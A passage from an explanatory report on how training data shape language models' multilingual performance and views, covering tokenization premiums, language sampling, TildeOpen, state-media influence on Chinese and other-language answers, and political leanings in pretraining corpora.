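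Researchers have known about this problem since at least 2023. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) recounts that Petrov and colleagues showed that year how much sequence lengths differ between languages, and Ahia and colleagues showed the effect on prices. The problem persists in some current models. Burkert and colleagues found that with Google's tokenizer, Tigrinya needed 3.4 times as many tokens per character as English, and Khmer 2.2 times as many. With the tokenizers of Mistral and NVIDIA, the same languages needed 10 to 13 times as many. These figures are a rough guide to how many more tokens a whole document needs, because characters carry different amounts of meaning in different scripts. Comparisons between tokenizers are more reliable because they use the same text, and Khmer can need about six times as many tokens with one tokenizer as with another.

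Even when a tokenizer splits text into bytes, the small units in which computers store it, some languages need more tokens than others for the same content. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) notes that these premiums remain because an English letter takes one byte and a Khmer character takes three. Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, propose adding tokens to a trained model so that a character that used to take several tokens takes only one. In tests on 12 languages, a small Llama model often had similar internal states for a text with and without the added tokens.

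A high premium certainly raises costs, but its effect on the quality of answers is harder to isolate. A high premium also means a billion training tokens contain less content. However, Yang's tests on African American English found that feeding models one character at a time did not consistently reduce the dialect gap. Tokenizers may matter more for Khmer, which differs from English far more than any English dialect does.

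### How much of training a language gets

Developers don't have to use languages in proportion to the available text. The rule described earlier for making shares more equal sets each language's share of training to

pᵢ = nᵢ^α / Σⱼ nⱼ^α

where nᵢ is the number of tokens available in language i and α is 1/T. With α = 1, every language gets its natural share, and with α = 0, all languages get the same share. If the whole training run has B tokens, the model reads language i's text pᵢB / nᵢ times on average.

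Suppose a developer has 1,000 billion tokens of English and 1 billion tokens of a smaller language, and trains a model on 1,000 billion tokens in total. At α = 0.3, English gets a weight of 1,000^0.3, or about 7.9, and the smaller language gets a weight of 1. The smaller language therefore makes up 1 / 8.9, or about 11%, of the training tokens.

| α | Smaller language's share of training | Times the model reads its text |
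|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.4% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 31 |
| 0.3 | 11.2% | 112 |

Changing α does not add any text, and a model does not learn 112 times as much from reading the same text 112 times. On the first few passes, it learns words and grammar that it can use in new sentences. Later, it mostly memorizes specific documents. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that about four passes are nearly as good as new text, after which the benefit shrinks. Bergmanis and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that the risk of memorization rises after three or four passes. In the example, staying within four passes limits the smaller language to 0.4% of training.

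Extra passes also leave less room in training for other languages. This can hurt the smaller language too, because a model can apply some of what it learns in one language to another. *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2023) tested this by training thousands of small models in about 250 languages. A moderate amount of text in other languages helped low-resource languages about as much as enlarging their own datasets by up to a third. The benefit was greatest when the languages had similar grammar. Too much text in other languages lowered performance, probably because the models ran out of capacity.

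Facts and reasoning seem to transfer between languages more easily than vocabulary. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) found that models nearly always reasoned in English, whatever language they answered in. A model that can interpret a chemistry question in Yoruba can therefore use chemistry it learned from English text, but it can't learn Yoruba idioms from that text.

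### TildeOpen's attempt at balance

Bergmanis and colleagues at the Latvian company Tilde tried to address several of these causes at once with TildeOpen, a base model with 30 billion parameters for 34 European languages. They contrast it with EuroLLM, another European model, for which about half of the training was in English and only 9% was in all the European languages outside the largest few.

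They first adjusted the mix of languages in the tokenizer's training sample until the same content took a similar number of tokens in each of 17 focus languages, which range from German and Russian to Latvian and Macedonian. They then repeated scarce text up to about 2.5 times. This raised Latvian from 9.8 billion tokens to 22.9 billion, but English still had 17 times as much, at 397 billion.

The order of training partly offset the remaining imbalance. The model trained on roughly equal amounts of each language for the first 7.5% of the run, on a mix closer to the amount of text available in each language for the next 67.5%, and on equal amounts again for the last 25%. This let it learn from the large supply of text in the biggest languages without finishing on a mix they dominated.

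The clearest improvement was in writing quality. Two professional editors marked the errors in texts the models generated in Latvian, and two others did the same for Estonian. TildeOpen made fewer than one error per 100 words in Latvian, compared with three for EuroLLM and almost ten for Google's Gemma 2. In Estonian it made about half as many errors as EuroLLM and less than a third as many as Gemma 2. The samples were small, between 2,000 and 4,000 words per model in each language. In a larger automatic test of grammar, TildeOpen scored 99.0% and the other models between 95.7% and 96.7%.

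TildeOpen did less well on knowledge, scoring 59.9% on a translated version of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, while Gemma 2 scored 69.3%. The balance of languages probably wasn't the cause, because EuroLLM and the Spanish model ALIA scored about the same as TildeOpen after training on two to three times as much text. Training took 1.5 million GPU-hours on a European supercomputer, far more than most language communities could afford. The team compared TildeOpen with other developers' models, which differ in many ways, so the results can't show how much of the improvement came from the order of training.

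### How large the gaps are now

The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, a chart published in August 2026, plots each language's number of speakers against its number of web addresses. It shows how unevenly the web covers languages. People have sometimes used it as evidence about model performance, but the Bank did not test any models for it.

The Bank's development report, from the same month, does cite performance figures from other studies. Across tests of language understanding, mathematics and general knowledge, models were on average about 45 percentage points less accurate in 16 African languages than in English and French. Dialect differences can reduce accuracy even within a large language. In one study, replacing a single key term in a formal Arabic sentence with its Egyptian equivalent cut a leading model's accuracy from 94% to about 65%.

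The best models no longer have a 45-point gap on academic questions. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* reports results on Global-MMLU, a version of MMLU in 42 languages, as a percentage of each model's English score. The table compares these results with the best from Anthropic's earlier models, which were tested on a different translation of MMLU, so the improvement is approximate.

| Language | Best earlier Claude model | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
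|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 96.8% | 96.6% | 99.4% |
| Swahili | 91.1% | 94.0% | 99.2% |
| Yoruba | 80.3% | 87.0% | 98.5% |

The gap on this test has almost closed for Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. The smaller Haiku 5.5 still scores 13% lower in Yoruba than in English, so people who use smaller models get worse service in Yoruba.

Skorobogat and colleagues argue that tests like this measure knowledge and reasoning more than language ability. In their analysis, models' scores on a multilingual mathematics test closely followed their scores on an English one, and most errors came from faulty reasoning rather than from misreading the question. They prefer round-trip translation, in which a model translates an English text into other languages and back, and a second model checks whether the meaning stayed the same.

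Their test sends each text through a chain of four languages. Gemini 3 Flash preserved the meaning in 97% of cases when all four were high-resource. Its rate fell to 78.5% on a chain through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, and to 40% on one through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani. The next best model, Gemma 4, scored 60% and 4% on those two chains. Long chains are a severe test because a single bad translation can ruin the result. The study also covered mostly open models.

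Burkert and colleagues, who work for the translation company RWS, tested 53 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, in one language at a time. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.88 for German and 0.29 for Fijian. Across 29 languages, scores correlated strongly (0.86) with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl. The correlation can't show how much each cause contributes to low scores, because a language with little text online may also have poor text, inefficient tokenization and a low weight in training.

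The gap is shrinking here too. Between the study's oldest models, from 2024, and its newest, from mid-2026, the average for low-resource languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51, while that for high-resource languages rose only from 0.82 to 0.85. The best recent models reached about 0.74 on low-resource languages, and models released since then may well do better. But the researchers chose only languages with a settled written standard, which excluded Kurdish, so speakers of less standardized languages may face larger gaps.

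Models also do worse on questions about local matters than on academic ones. In *AfrIFact* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged claims about culture and news with about 98% accuracy in English and an average of 80% across ten African languages. Supplying evidence raised the African-language average only to about 82%, which suggests that missing facts were not the main problem.

Poor performance may discourage people from using AI at all. In *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025) estimate that countries with low-resource languages have about 20% fewer AI users than their wealth and population would predict. Other barriers are probably much larger. In *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026) report that internet users in high-income countries visited ChatGPT nearly 50 times as often as those in low-income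 countries in May 2025. They also cite the cost of mobile data and a lack of digital skills as barriers.

### Fluency without a community's knowledge

Suppose a developer machine-translates a billion English pages into Quechua and trains a model on them. If the translations are good, the model will write fluent Quechua, and Quechua speakers will be able to ask it about medicine or tax law in their own language. But the model will have learned nothing from Quechua speakers, because everything in its training text, including the assumptions about family, religion and what is worth explaining, will have come from people who wrote in English.

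Some real languages are close to this case, including the many whose text in *FineWeb2* comes mostly from Bible and Wikipedia sites. Maltese has one of the smallest shares of Common Crawl among the languages that Burkert and colleagues tested, yet it scored about 0.74 in translation. They suggest the score is partly due to Maltese being an official EU language, which gives developers carefully translated documents to train models on. Training on EU regulations could make a model excellent at Maltese while giving it little information about life in Malta.

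Bergmanis and colleagues provide some evidence that a model can write a language badly and still score higher on tests of knowledge than a more fluent model. Because translated MMLU questions keep their American context, they also used European national school exams in the original languages. TildeOpen scored 66.6% on these exams, about four points ahead of EuroLLM and ALIA. Gemma 2 scored 71.2%, despite making roughly ten times as many errors in Latvian. School exams only partly measure a community's knowledge, and they measure its outlook even less.

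Fluent text can also hide a weak grasp of the language. In *M-GATE*, linguists wrote sentences to expose models' weaknesses, and 29 of the 53 models did no better than chance at telling which were grammatical. Models did much better on ordinary errors. They accepted ungrammatical sentences more often than they rejected correct ones.

Synthetic text, which a model generates, can supply more examples of a language's grammar, and the World Bank describes it as an option where real data are scarce or sensitive. But it has the same limitation as translated text, because a model can't generate community knowledge it never learned. The Bank also warns of model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output drift toward the most common patterns and lose the rarer ones. This would most harm groups with little text in the original data.

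The direction of translation affects whether a model learns to write a language from original text or from machine translations. To teach TildeOpen to translate, the team collected news articles in each language and had Gemma 2 translate them into English. TildeOpen then learned to produce the original article from the English version. The machine translation was only the prompt, so the Latvian that the model learned to write came from Latvian news sites.

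## How state-controlled media reach model answers

In a language with little text online, a government's news outlets can supply a noticeable share of what a model learns. Chinese has far more text, but official wording is still common enough on some political topics that it may affect models' answers. The most thorough evidence comes from six studies in *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Five trace Chinese text from newspapers through training data to models' answers, and the other looks for a similar pattern in 37 other countries.

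### Scripted news in a Chinese corpus

The Publicity Department of China's Communist Party sends scripts to newspapers, which publish them as ordinary articles. Earlier research identified about 530,000 articles from 2012 to 2022 that probably followed such scripts. Waight and colleagues combined these with almost 200,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They call all of this "state-coordinated media" and avoid the word "propaganda" because people often use it to attack media they oppose.

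The team then searched for this text in CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl, which has 189 million Chinese documents. Their software compared documents by the five-word sequences they contain. If sequence k appears aₖ times in one document and bₖ times in another, their similarity is

Σ aₖbₖ / (√Σ aₖ² × √Σ bₖ²)

and the team counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. Two documents with 500 different sequences each would have to share 100 of them. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One saw signs of copying in 86% of them and the other in 95%.

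About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. For football and the weather, it was close to the overall average. Because a model's answer depends on what the prompt is about, this text could influence answers about politics much more than its overall share suggests.

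Most matching documents shared only some passages with a state-coordinated article. Only 12% came from a known government or news website, so official wording had evidently spread well beyond the sites that first published it. The matches outnumber documents from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to 1, but that ratio counts state-coordinated text wherever it appears and Wikipedia's text only on its own site. When the researchers searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio was about 12 to 1.

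### Phrases that commercial models can complete

OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose their training text, so researchers tested what the companies' models had memorized. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and checked how closely its continuation resembled the real ending. Five GPT and Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state-coordinated phrases and did no better on the others.

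The team found that official slogans were harder to guess from their openings than ordinary phrases were. In a sample of CulturaX, 6% of the state-coordinated openings had only one continuation, compared with 44% of the ordinary ones. A stricter definition of a match cut the completion rates roughly in half.

This is good evidence that commercial models trained on official wording, although the wording may have come from any of the many sites that repeat it. The percentages don't show how much state media the companies' corpora contain, because the team deliberately chose phrases that a model was likely to memorize.

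### Training Llama on scripted news

Finding text in a corpus doesn't show that it changes a model's answers. To test this, Waight and colleagues gave extra training to Llama 2, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters that had seen very little Chinese. They made three versions:

- One trained on scripted news articles.
- One trained on unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, which resembled the scripted ones in broad topic, year and length.
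- One trained on ordinary Chinese pages from CulturaX, without the documents that resembled state-coordinated media.

All three versions then received the same training in answering questions, mostly in English. The team asked each version 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system, then used GPT-4o to judge whether each version's answers were more favourable to China's government than those of a Llama model without the extra Chinese text.

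After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer in Chinese almost 80% of the time. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the model without extra Chinese text answered that it is. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles denied it and described China's socialist system as a form of democracy. Training on scripted news also affected answers in other languages, especially traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with simplified Chinese. Repeating the experiment with Llama 3.1 led to similar conclusions.

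However, the unscripted articles and ordinary web pages also made answers more favourable, though by less. Some of the effect therefore comes from Chinese text in general. Chinese writers may think better of their government than people who write about it in English, and censorship removes some of their criticism. Official wording may also have survived in passages too short for the software to match.

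The difference between scripted and unscripted news is more informative because both came from state-controlled newspapers. It suggests that the government's scripts have an effect beyond that of other Chinese news. But the team matched the articles only by broad topic, so the scripted ones may also have covered more flattering events.

The experiment gave state media a much better chance to influence the model than ordinary training does. The scripted version's extra text was all scripted articles, and they came last in training, when text tends to have a stronger effect. The effect also shrank when the team used Chinese translations of the question-answering examples, so post-training can weaken state media's influence on a model. The 80% figure measures how often the answers were more favourable, not by how much.

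### Chinese and English answers from the same model

If state-coordinated text influences commercial models, the models should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues registered this prediction before testing it on GPT-3.5. They put each question to the model in both languages and translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing the prompt language. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons for questions about China. For other questions they did so in 52.8%, close to chance, so the model was not more positive in Chinese about everything.

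A larger test used a language model to judge which answers were more favourable to China. It rated the Chinese-language answer more favourable in 88.2% of comparisons for Claude Opus and 84.0% for GPT-4o, compared with 68.8% for the smaller Claude Sonnet and 72.6% for GPT-3.5. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese. Friendly coverage of allied governments in state media might explain this, but national pride among Chinese writers would not obviously do so.

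The pattern also held for real questions about Xi or the Communist Party, including 822 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. In a small sample of WildChat conversations about Chinese politics, about half of the users asked ChatGPT to write something, often a school essay or a document for work. Official descriptions of China's politics could therefore reach people who have never used a chatbot.

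These tests can't separate the effects of state media, other Chinese text and the companies' post-training. They do show that the slant appears in products people use.

### The pattern across countries

To study other countries, the researchers chose 37, such as Poland, Vietnam and Turkmenistan, that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main national language. Domestic media probably supply much of the text in that language about national politics. The researchers asked four GPT and Claude models about each country, its institutions and its leaders, in the national language and in English. They then compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, an annual ranking by Reporters Without Borders. The less free a country's media, the more often the models answered more favourably in its own language than in English.

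This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from the others in many ways. Several are poorer and have less text online, and a model that writes a language badly might give bland, positive answers in it. But it should then also be more positive about other countries, and the team generally found no such pattern when they asked about the United States. The result was much the same when they used Spanish instead of English for comparison, so unusually critical English text doesn't seem to be the cause either.

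Languages are also an imperfect proxy for media systems. Hindi represents India and Afrikaans represents South Africa, although both countries have a large English-language press.

The team found some evidence that other institutions can have a similar influence. In a smaller study of vaccination schedules, models appeared to draw on public health information from the country whose language the user wrote in. Learning from a government's text is useful when a user asks which vaccines a child needs in that country.

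### What newer models do

Most of these tests used models that companies have since replaced. Waight and colleagues maintain a website where they repeat some of the studies on current models, and the main patterns persist. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* reports that GPT-5.5 still gave more favourable answers in the languages of countries with less open media, this time in a sample of 38 countries.

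Comparing a model's answers across languages can miss favourable treatment that appears in both. In the website's *Model Audit*, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was more favourable to China in Chinese than in English in only 59% of comparisons, because its English answers were already strongly favourable and described China's political system in the government's own terms.

The team therefore also compared models with one another within each language. Against an average model, the odds were about 40 to 1 that DeepSeek V4 Pro would give the answer more favourable to China, which corresponds to about 98% of comparisons. A slant this strong in English suggests that the developer's choices in selecting data or in post-training matter, as well as the text on the web.

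In an independent study of views on the war in Ukraine, *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements in 112 languages. The score, which can range from −100 to 100, is average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones. The models leaned toward Ukraine in every language, but much more strongly in Ukrainian (−70) than in Russian (−45). Answers also tended to be more favorable to Russia in the languages of countries where the public likes Russia more (r = 0.57 across 35 countries).

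Chupilkin suggests that information warfare may have shaped the training text, but he didn't trace any text. The score closest to Russia's side, −27, was in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. The country has close military ties with Russia, but Sango also has very little text online, which suggests another explanation. A model that barely understood the statements might rate them all near the middle, which would move the score toward zero.

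### How much of the web comes from state media

A state's influence on training data depends partly on how much other text exists in the same language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* measures this with WorldStateMedia, a dataset of 118 million articles extracted from FineWeb and FineWeb-2. The dataset labels each outlet as independent, like the BBC, or controlled, like Russia's RT. The labels come from State Media Monitor, a project that assesses outlets' funding, ownership and editorial independence. The last column of the table is the product of the other two.

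| Language | State media's share of all pages | Controlled outlets' share of state media pages | Controlled outlets' share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |

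Hausa and Khmer have almost the same share of state media, but nearly all of it is independent in Hausa and most of it is controlled in Khmer. The table doesn't show which governments control the outlets, and broadcasters from several countries may publish in the same language. A "controlled" label also doesn't mean an article is false. The category includes Qatar's Al Jazeera as well as RT.

State media sites supply only 0.2% of FineWeb-2's Chinese pages, far less than the 1.64% of Chinese documents that Waight and colleagues matched in CulturaX. The two corpora differ, but much of the gap probably arises because WorldStateMedia counts articles on state media's own sites but not copies elsewhere. Its figures for other languages may be too low for the same reason.

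In English, the controlled share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, mostly because pages from independent broadcasters nearly disappeared. State media as a whole fell from 0.36% of English pages to 0.19% over the same period, after a brief peak of 0.6% in 2017. This means independent outlets fell from about 0.22% of all English pages to 0.01%, while controlled outlets rose from about 0.14% to 0.18%.

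State-controlled outlets' share of pages jumped twice. In 2016, their page count more than doubled while that of independent outlets held steady. From late 2024, independent outlets' page count fell several-fold while that of controlled outlets changed much less. The researchers attribute the second jump to publishers opting out of crawling. They inferred this from page counts, but it fits the higher blocking rates among reliable news sites. Governments that want a large audience have little reason to block crawlers or charge readers.

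The figures are also higher because State Media Monitor moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Europe, from the independent category to the controlled one in 2025. WorldStateMedia applies the 2025 labels to every year, so a Voice of America article from 2013 counts as controlled. The agency accounts for about 9 million English pages, more than all of Russia's state outlets. The reclassification does not create the trend, because the controlled share still rises from 33% to 82% with the 2022 labels.

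State media can also influence an assistant that looks things up, even if its training text contained none. In one experiment, researchers gave four older models news articles along with questions about who owns disputed territories. Articles from one claimant's state media moved answers toward that country's position, and articles in English, which governments write mainly for foreigners, had the strongest effect. Answers were more consistent across languages when the models could read state media from all the claimants.

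### Filtering Russian propaganda out of TildeOpen

Developers can respond by removing state media from their training data. Bergmanis and colleagues did this for TildeOpen and believe they were the first. They cite the Pravda network, a group of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian claims in many languages. The network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, and investigators concluded that it was probably aimed mainly at AI training data rather than human readers.

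The team first blocked websites using lists that covered all languages and included outlets under European Union sanctions, sites that Latvia's media regulator had restricted, and the Pravda network. They still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text. They therefore used software to sort the Russian documents into 200 groups by vocabulary and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT topics. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

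Bergmanis and colleagues describe compliance with the website bans as "a legal obligation and not a research decision or an editorial choice". The EU bans concern broadcasting and distributing these outlets' content, so it is debatable whether they also cover training a model. The team gives a different reason for deleting whole topics, which is that Russian web text on them over-represents the views that the state permits. Russians can go to prison for up to 15 years for publicly opposing the war, and the law also restricts positive discussion of LGBT people.

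One objection is that deleting these topics is itself a political choice. Exiled journalists, opponents of the war and many people in Latvia and Ukraine also use Russian, and a filter that deletes whole topics removes their writing along with the government's. It also removes what gay Russians have written about their own lives, much as C4's blocklist removed harmless English pages about gay people. TildeOpen then learns about these subjects mostly from people who write in other languages.

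The team also applied this filter to only one language because, they say, the other languages in their data come from places where people can express a range of views. But Turkish is one of those languages, and Türkiye was in the lowest press freedom category in the study of 37 countries. Controlled outlets also supply almost all the state media pages in Serbian. Russia's penalties for dissent are a reason to treat its text differently, but how much repression justifies a filter is a political judgement.

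A model trained on the unfiltered text would also represent some Russians better than others, because Russia's government has already decided which Russians can publish safely.

It is unclear how well the filtering worked, because Bergmanis and colleagues didn't test the model for political bias or train a version without the filter. They acknowledge that they may have lost cultural nuance, for example from forums, and that the model may still repeat Russian propaganda. Blocking websites probably misses a lot, because only 12% of the matching documents in CulturaX came from known government or news sites.

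A developer could instead search for copied passages, as Waight and colleagues did, and remove only the pages that repeat state articles. This would keep a Russian forum thread about the war, unless someone had pasted a long official text into it. The developer would first need a large collection of each government's articles and would still have to decide which governments to include.

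## Do training sources determine a model's opinions and cultural knowledge?

Tilde's team deleted Russian documents about war and geopolitics on the assumption that a model picks up the outlook of its training text. Tests such as the one with scripted Chinese news suggest that it can. But companies also post-train the assistants that people use, which can change or even reverse the opinions a model expresses. Post-training seems to have much less effect on a model's knowledge of a community.

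### Training models on partisan text

In an early experiment, Feng, Park and colleagues trained copies of two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on extra text (*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, 2023). They used six collections of similar size, each containing left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning writing from either news outlets or Reddit. They then gave the models the Political Compass test, a 62-statement online questionnaire that produces an economic score (left to right) and a social score (liberal to conservative), each from −10 to 10.

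Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. The largest reported shift was in RoBERTa's social score, which went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news text by 0.64. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push the model to either extreme.

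The extra text also affected how well the RoBERTa versions detected hate speech after Feng and colleagues trained them for that task. The version trained on left-leaning Reddit posts did better on abuse of Black people than the one trained on right-leaning posts (89.8 against 88.0), but worse on abuse of white people (85.1 against 86.9). The differences are small, and the pattern isn't uniform, since the right-leaning version did worse on abuse of men.

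Because the copies differed only in their extra text, this is good evidence that partisan writing can cause a shift. But as in the Chinese experiment, the extra text came last and was not mixed with other text, so the effect in ordinary pretraining may be much smaller.

### Political leanings in real training data

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined the training data of three open model families, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, which they chose because their data don't overlap. They sampled between about 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each dataset, excluding code and mathematics, and used two language models to label each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

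| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Olmo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference data | Olmo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

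In every dataset, more than nine in ten documents were neutral, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones. In a test on news articles, the labelling method found 75% of the right-leaning articles and only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger. A separate count, based on the known leanings of news outlets, also showed more left-leaning than right-leaning material in Dolma 3, Dolmino 3 and RefinedWeb.

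The researchers then compared the data with the models' answers on eight policy issues, including migration, social welfare and environmental protection. If S documents support a policy and O oppose it, the dataset's stance is

(S − O) / (S + O)

so 300 documents in favour and 100 against give a stance of 0.5. To find the models' stances, the team used 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. They varied the wording and instructions and sampled repeatedly, which gave 2,160 answers per statement.

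Policies with more support in the training data also tended to get more support in the models' outputs. Across seven pairings of a model with a dataset it had trained on, the correlation averaged 0.88, ranging from 0.66 for Pythia to 0.96 for the version of Olmo 3 trained on example answers.

### What a correlation across eight issues can show

Each of these correlations rests on eight points, one per issue. A standard approximation for the 95% confidence interval of a correlation r across n points is

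tanh(artanh r ± 1.96 / √(n − 3))

A correlation of r = 0.88 with n = 8 gives a confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.98, which matches the one Ceron and colleagues report for Falcon 2. Pythia's interval runs from −0.09 to 0.93, so its true correlation could be zero.

The eight issues aren't independent either. People who want more social welfare also tend to want more environmental protection and fewer limits on migration. A left-leaning dataset will therefore match a left-leaning model on most of the eight issues, even if the model didn't learn its stances from that dataset.

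The similarity of the corpora causes a further problem. The stances of the four pretraining corpora correlate with one another at 0.96 on average. Suppose that Falcon 2's stances correlate at 0.88 with those in its own corpus, and that this corpus correlates at 0.96 with Dolma 3. The correlation between Falcon 2 and Dolma 3, which Falcon 2 never trained on, must then lie within

0.88 × 0.96 ± √((1 − 0.88²)(1 − 0.96²))

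or between 0.71 and 0.98. A high correlation therefore can't distinguish the data a model learned from and another developer's data.

These corpora all lean the same way politically, which makes comparing the models less informative. The differences in degree don't fit a simple causal account either. The Pile has the highest ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents among the pretraining corpora, yet Pythia, which was trained on it, was the only model with a slight tendency to support restrictive migration policy. Pythia also gave many invalid answers, which may explain the mismatch. Ceron and colleagues say their results are associative and don't show that altering the data would shift a model's stance in proportion.

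Their comparison of Olmo 3 before and after post-training is more useful. The base model already leaned in the same direction as the later versions, though less strongly on most issues. Post-training therefore doesn't seem to have created the lean, but it may have strengthened it. The post-training data had a smaller share of political documents than the pretraining data, but its political documents were more one-sided.

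### Tracing food and clothing to training documents

Cultural knowledge is easier to trace than opinion, because a researcher can search a corpus for a term such as "miso soup". In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) searched Dolma, the training corpus of OLMo-7B, an early Olmo base model. They prompted the model with openings such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, he probably likes to eat" and collected 300 completions for each of 110 cultures. They did the same for clothing, then used another model to extract the foods and garments, which they call symbols.

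For each symbol, they looked for documents that linked it to a culture. A document counted if the symbol and the culture appeared within 2,048 tokens of each other, the most text the model could read at once, and if it mentioned that culture at least as often as all the others combined. If it mentioned the culture less often than that, but at least half as often as the others combined, the symbol and the culture had to be within two sentences of each other. The contribution score is then

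(documents linking the symbol to the culture) / (all documents containing the symbol)

The team calculated this score for each culture for which the model had produced the symbol. They classified an association as memorized if the culture's score was at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average. By this test, the model had memorized that biryani is Indian but had not memorized a link between roast turkey and any one culture. For symbols that the model produced for only a few cultures, the team used a simpler rule.

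The model had memorized at least one food for 97 of the 110 cultures, but at least one garment for only 45. It tended to memorize more for cultures that appeared in more documents, with rank correlations of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing.

Even so, the model rarely used these associations. Symbols that it produced for at least half of all cultures, such as chicken, rice and jeans, made up 79% of its responses about food and 91% of those about clothing. Memorized symbols made up 4% of the food responses and less than 1% of the clothing responses. Memorized foods appeared in about 42% of responses for Mexico but in none for Trinidad. The model also gave less frequently mentioned cultures the symbols of more familiar ones, such as describing South Koreans in kimonos.

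Li and colleagues attribute the generic answers to word frequency. Almost all the generic clothing words appeared at least 1,000 times as often in the corpus as the memorized ones. They tested a base model, so post-training can't be the explanation.

The method identifies documents the model could have learned an association from, but nobody removed those documents and retrained the model to check. A generic answer may also be correct, since a neighbour from Trinidad may well be wearing jeans. OLMo-7B is much weaker than current models, which can learn facts that appear less often in training data, so the percentages are probably out of date. The link between how often a culture appears in the data and how much a model learns about it still fits the evidence from smaller languages.

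### Whose opinions models seemed to share in 2023

Two studies from 2023 compared models' answers to opinion polls with people's. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. They compared the probabilities a model gave to the options with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. For a question with N ordered options, the similarity is

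1 − W / (N − 1)

where W is the smallest average distance that probability must move along the scale to turn the model's answers into the group's. A perfect match scores 1. The table shows the results for two OpenAI models.

| Group | davinci (base model) | text-davinci-003 (post-trained) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
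| Income below $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The base model was closest to moderates and people on low incomes, while the post-trained one was closest to liberals and people on high incomes. The groups closest to the post-trained model resemble the workers who rated answers for OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT models, who were mostly young and had degrees. Almost none were over 65. OpenAI hadn't disclosed who rated answers for its later models, so the link to raters is only suggestive. AI21's post-trained model stayed close to its base models, so post-training doesn't always cause this shift.

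The post-trained OpenAI model matched the opinions of every group, even liberals, less well than the base model did. It typically gave more than 99% of the probability to a single option, whereas members of any group disagree with one another. For example, its answers showed near-universal approval of Joe Biden, which reflected the most common view among liberals but not the range of their opinions.

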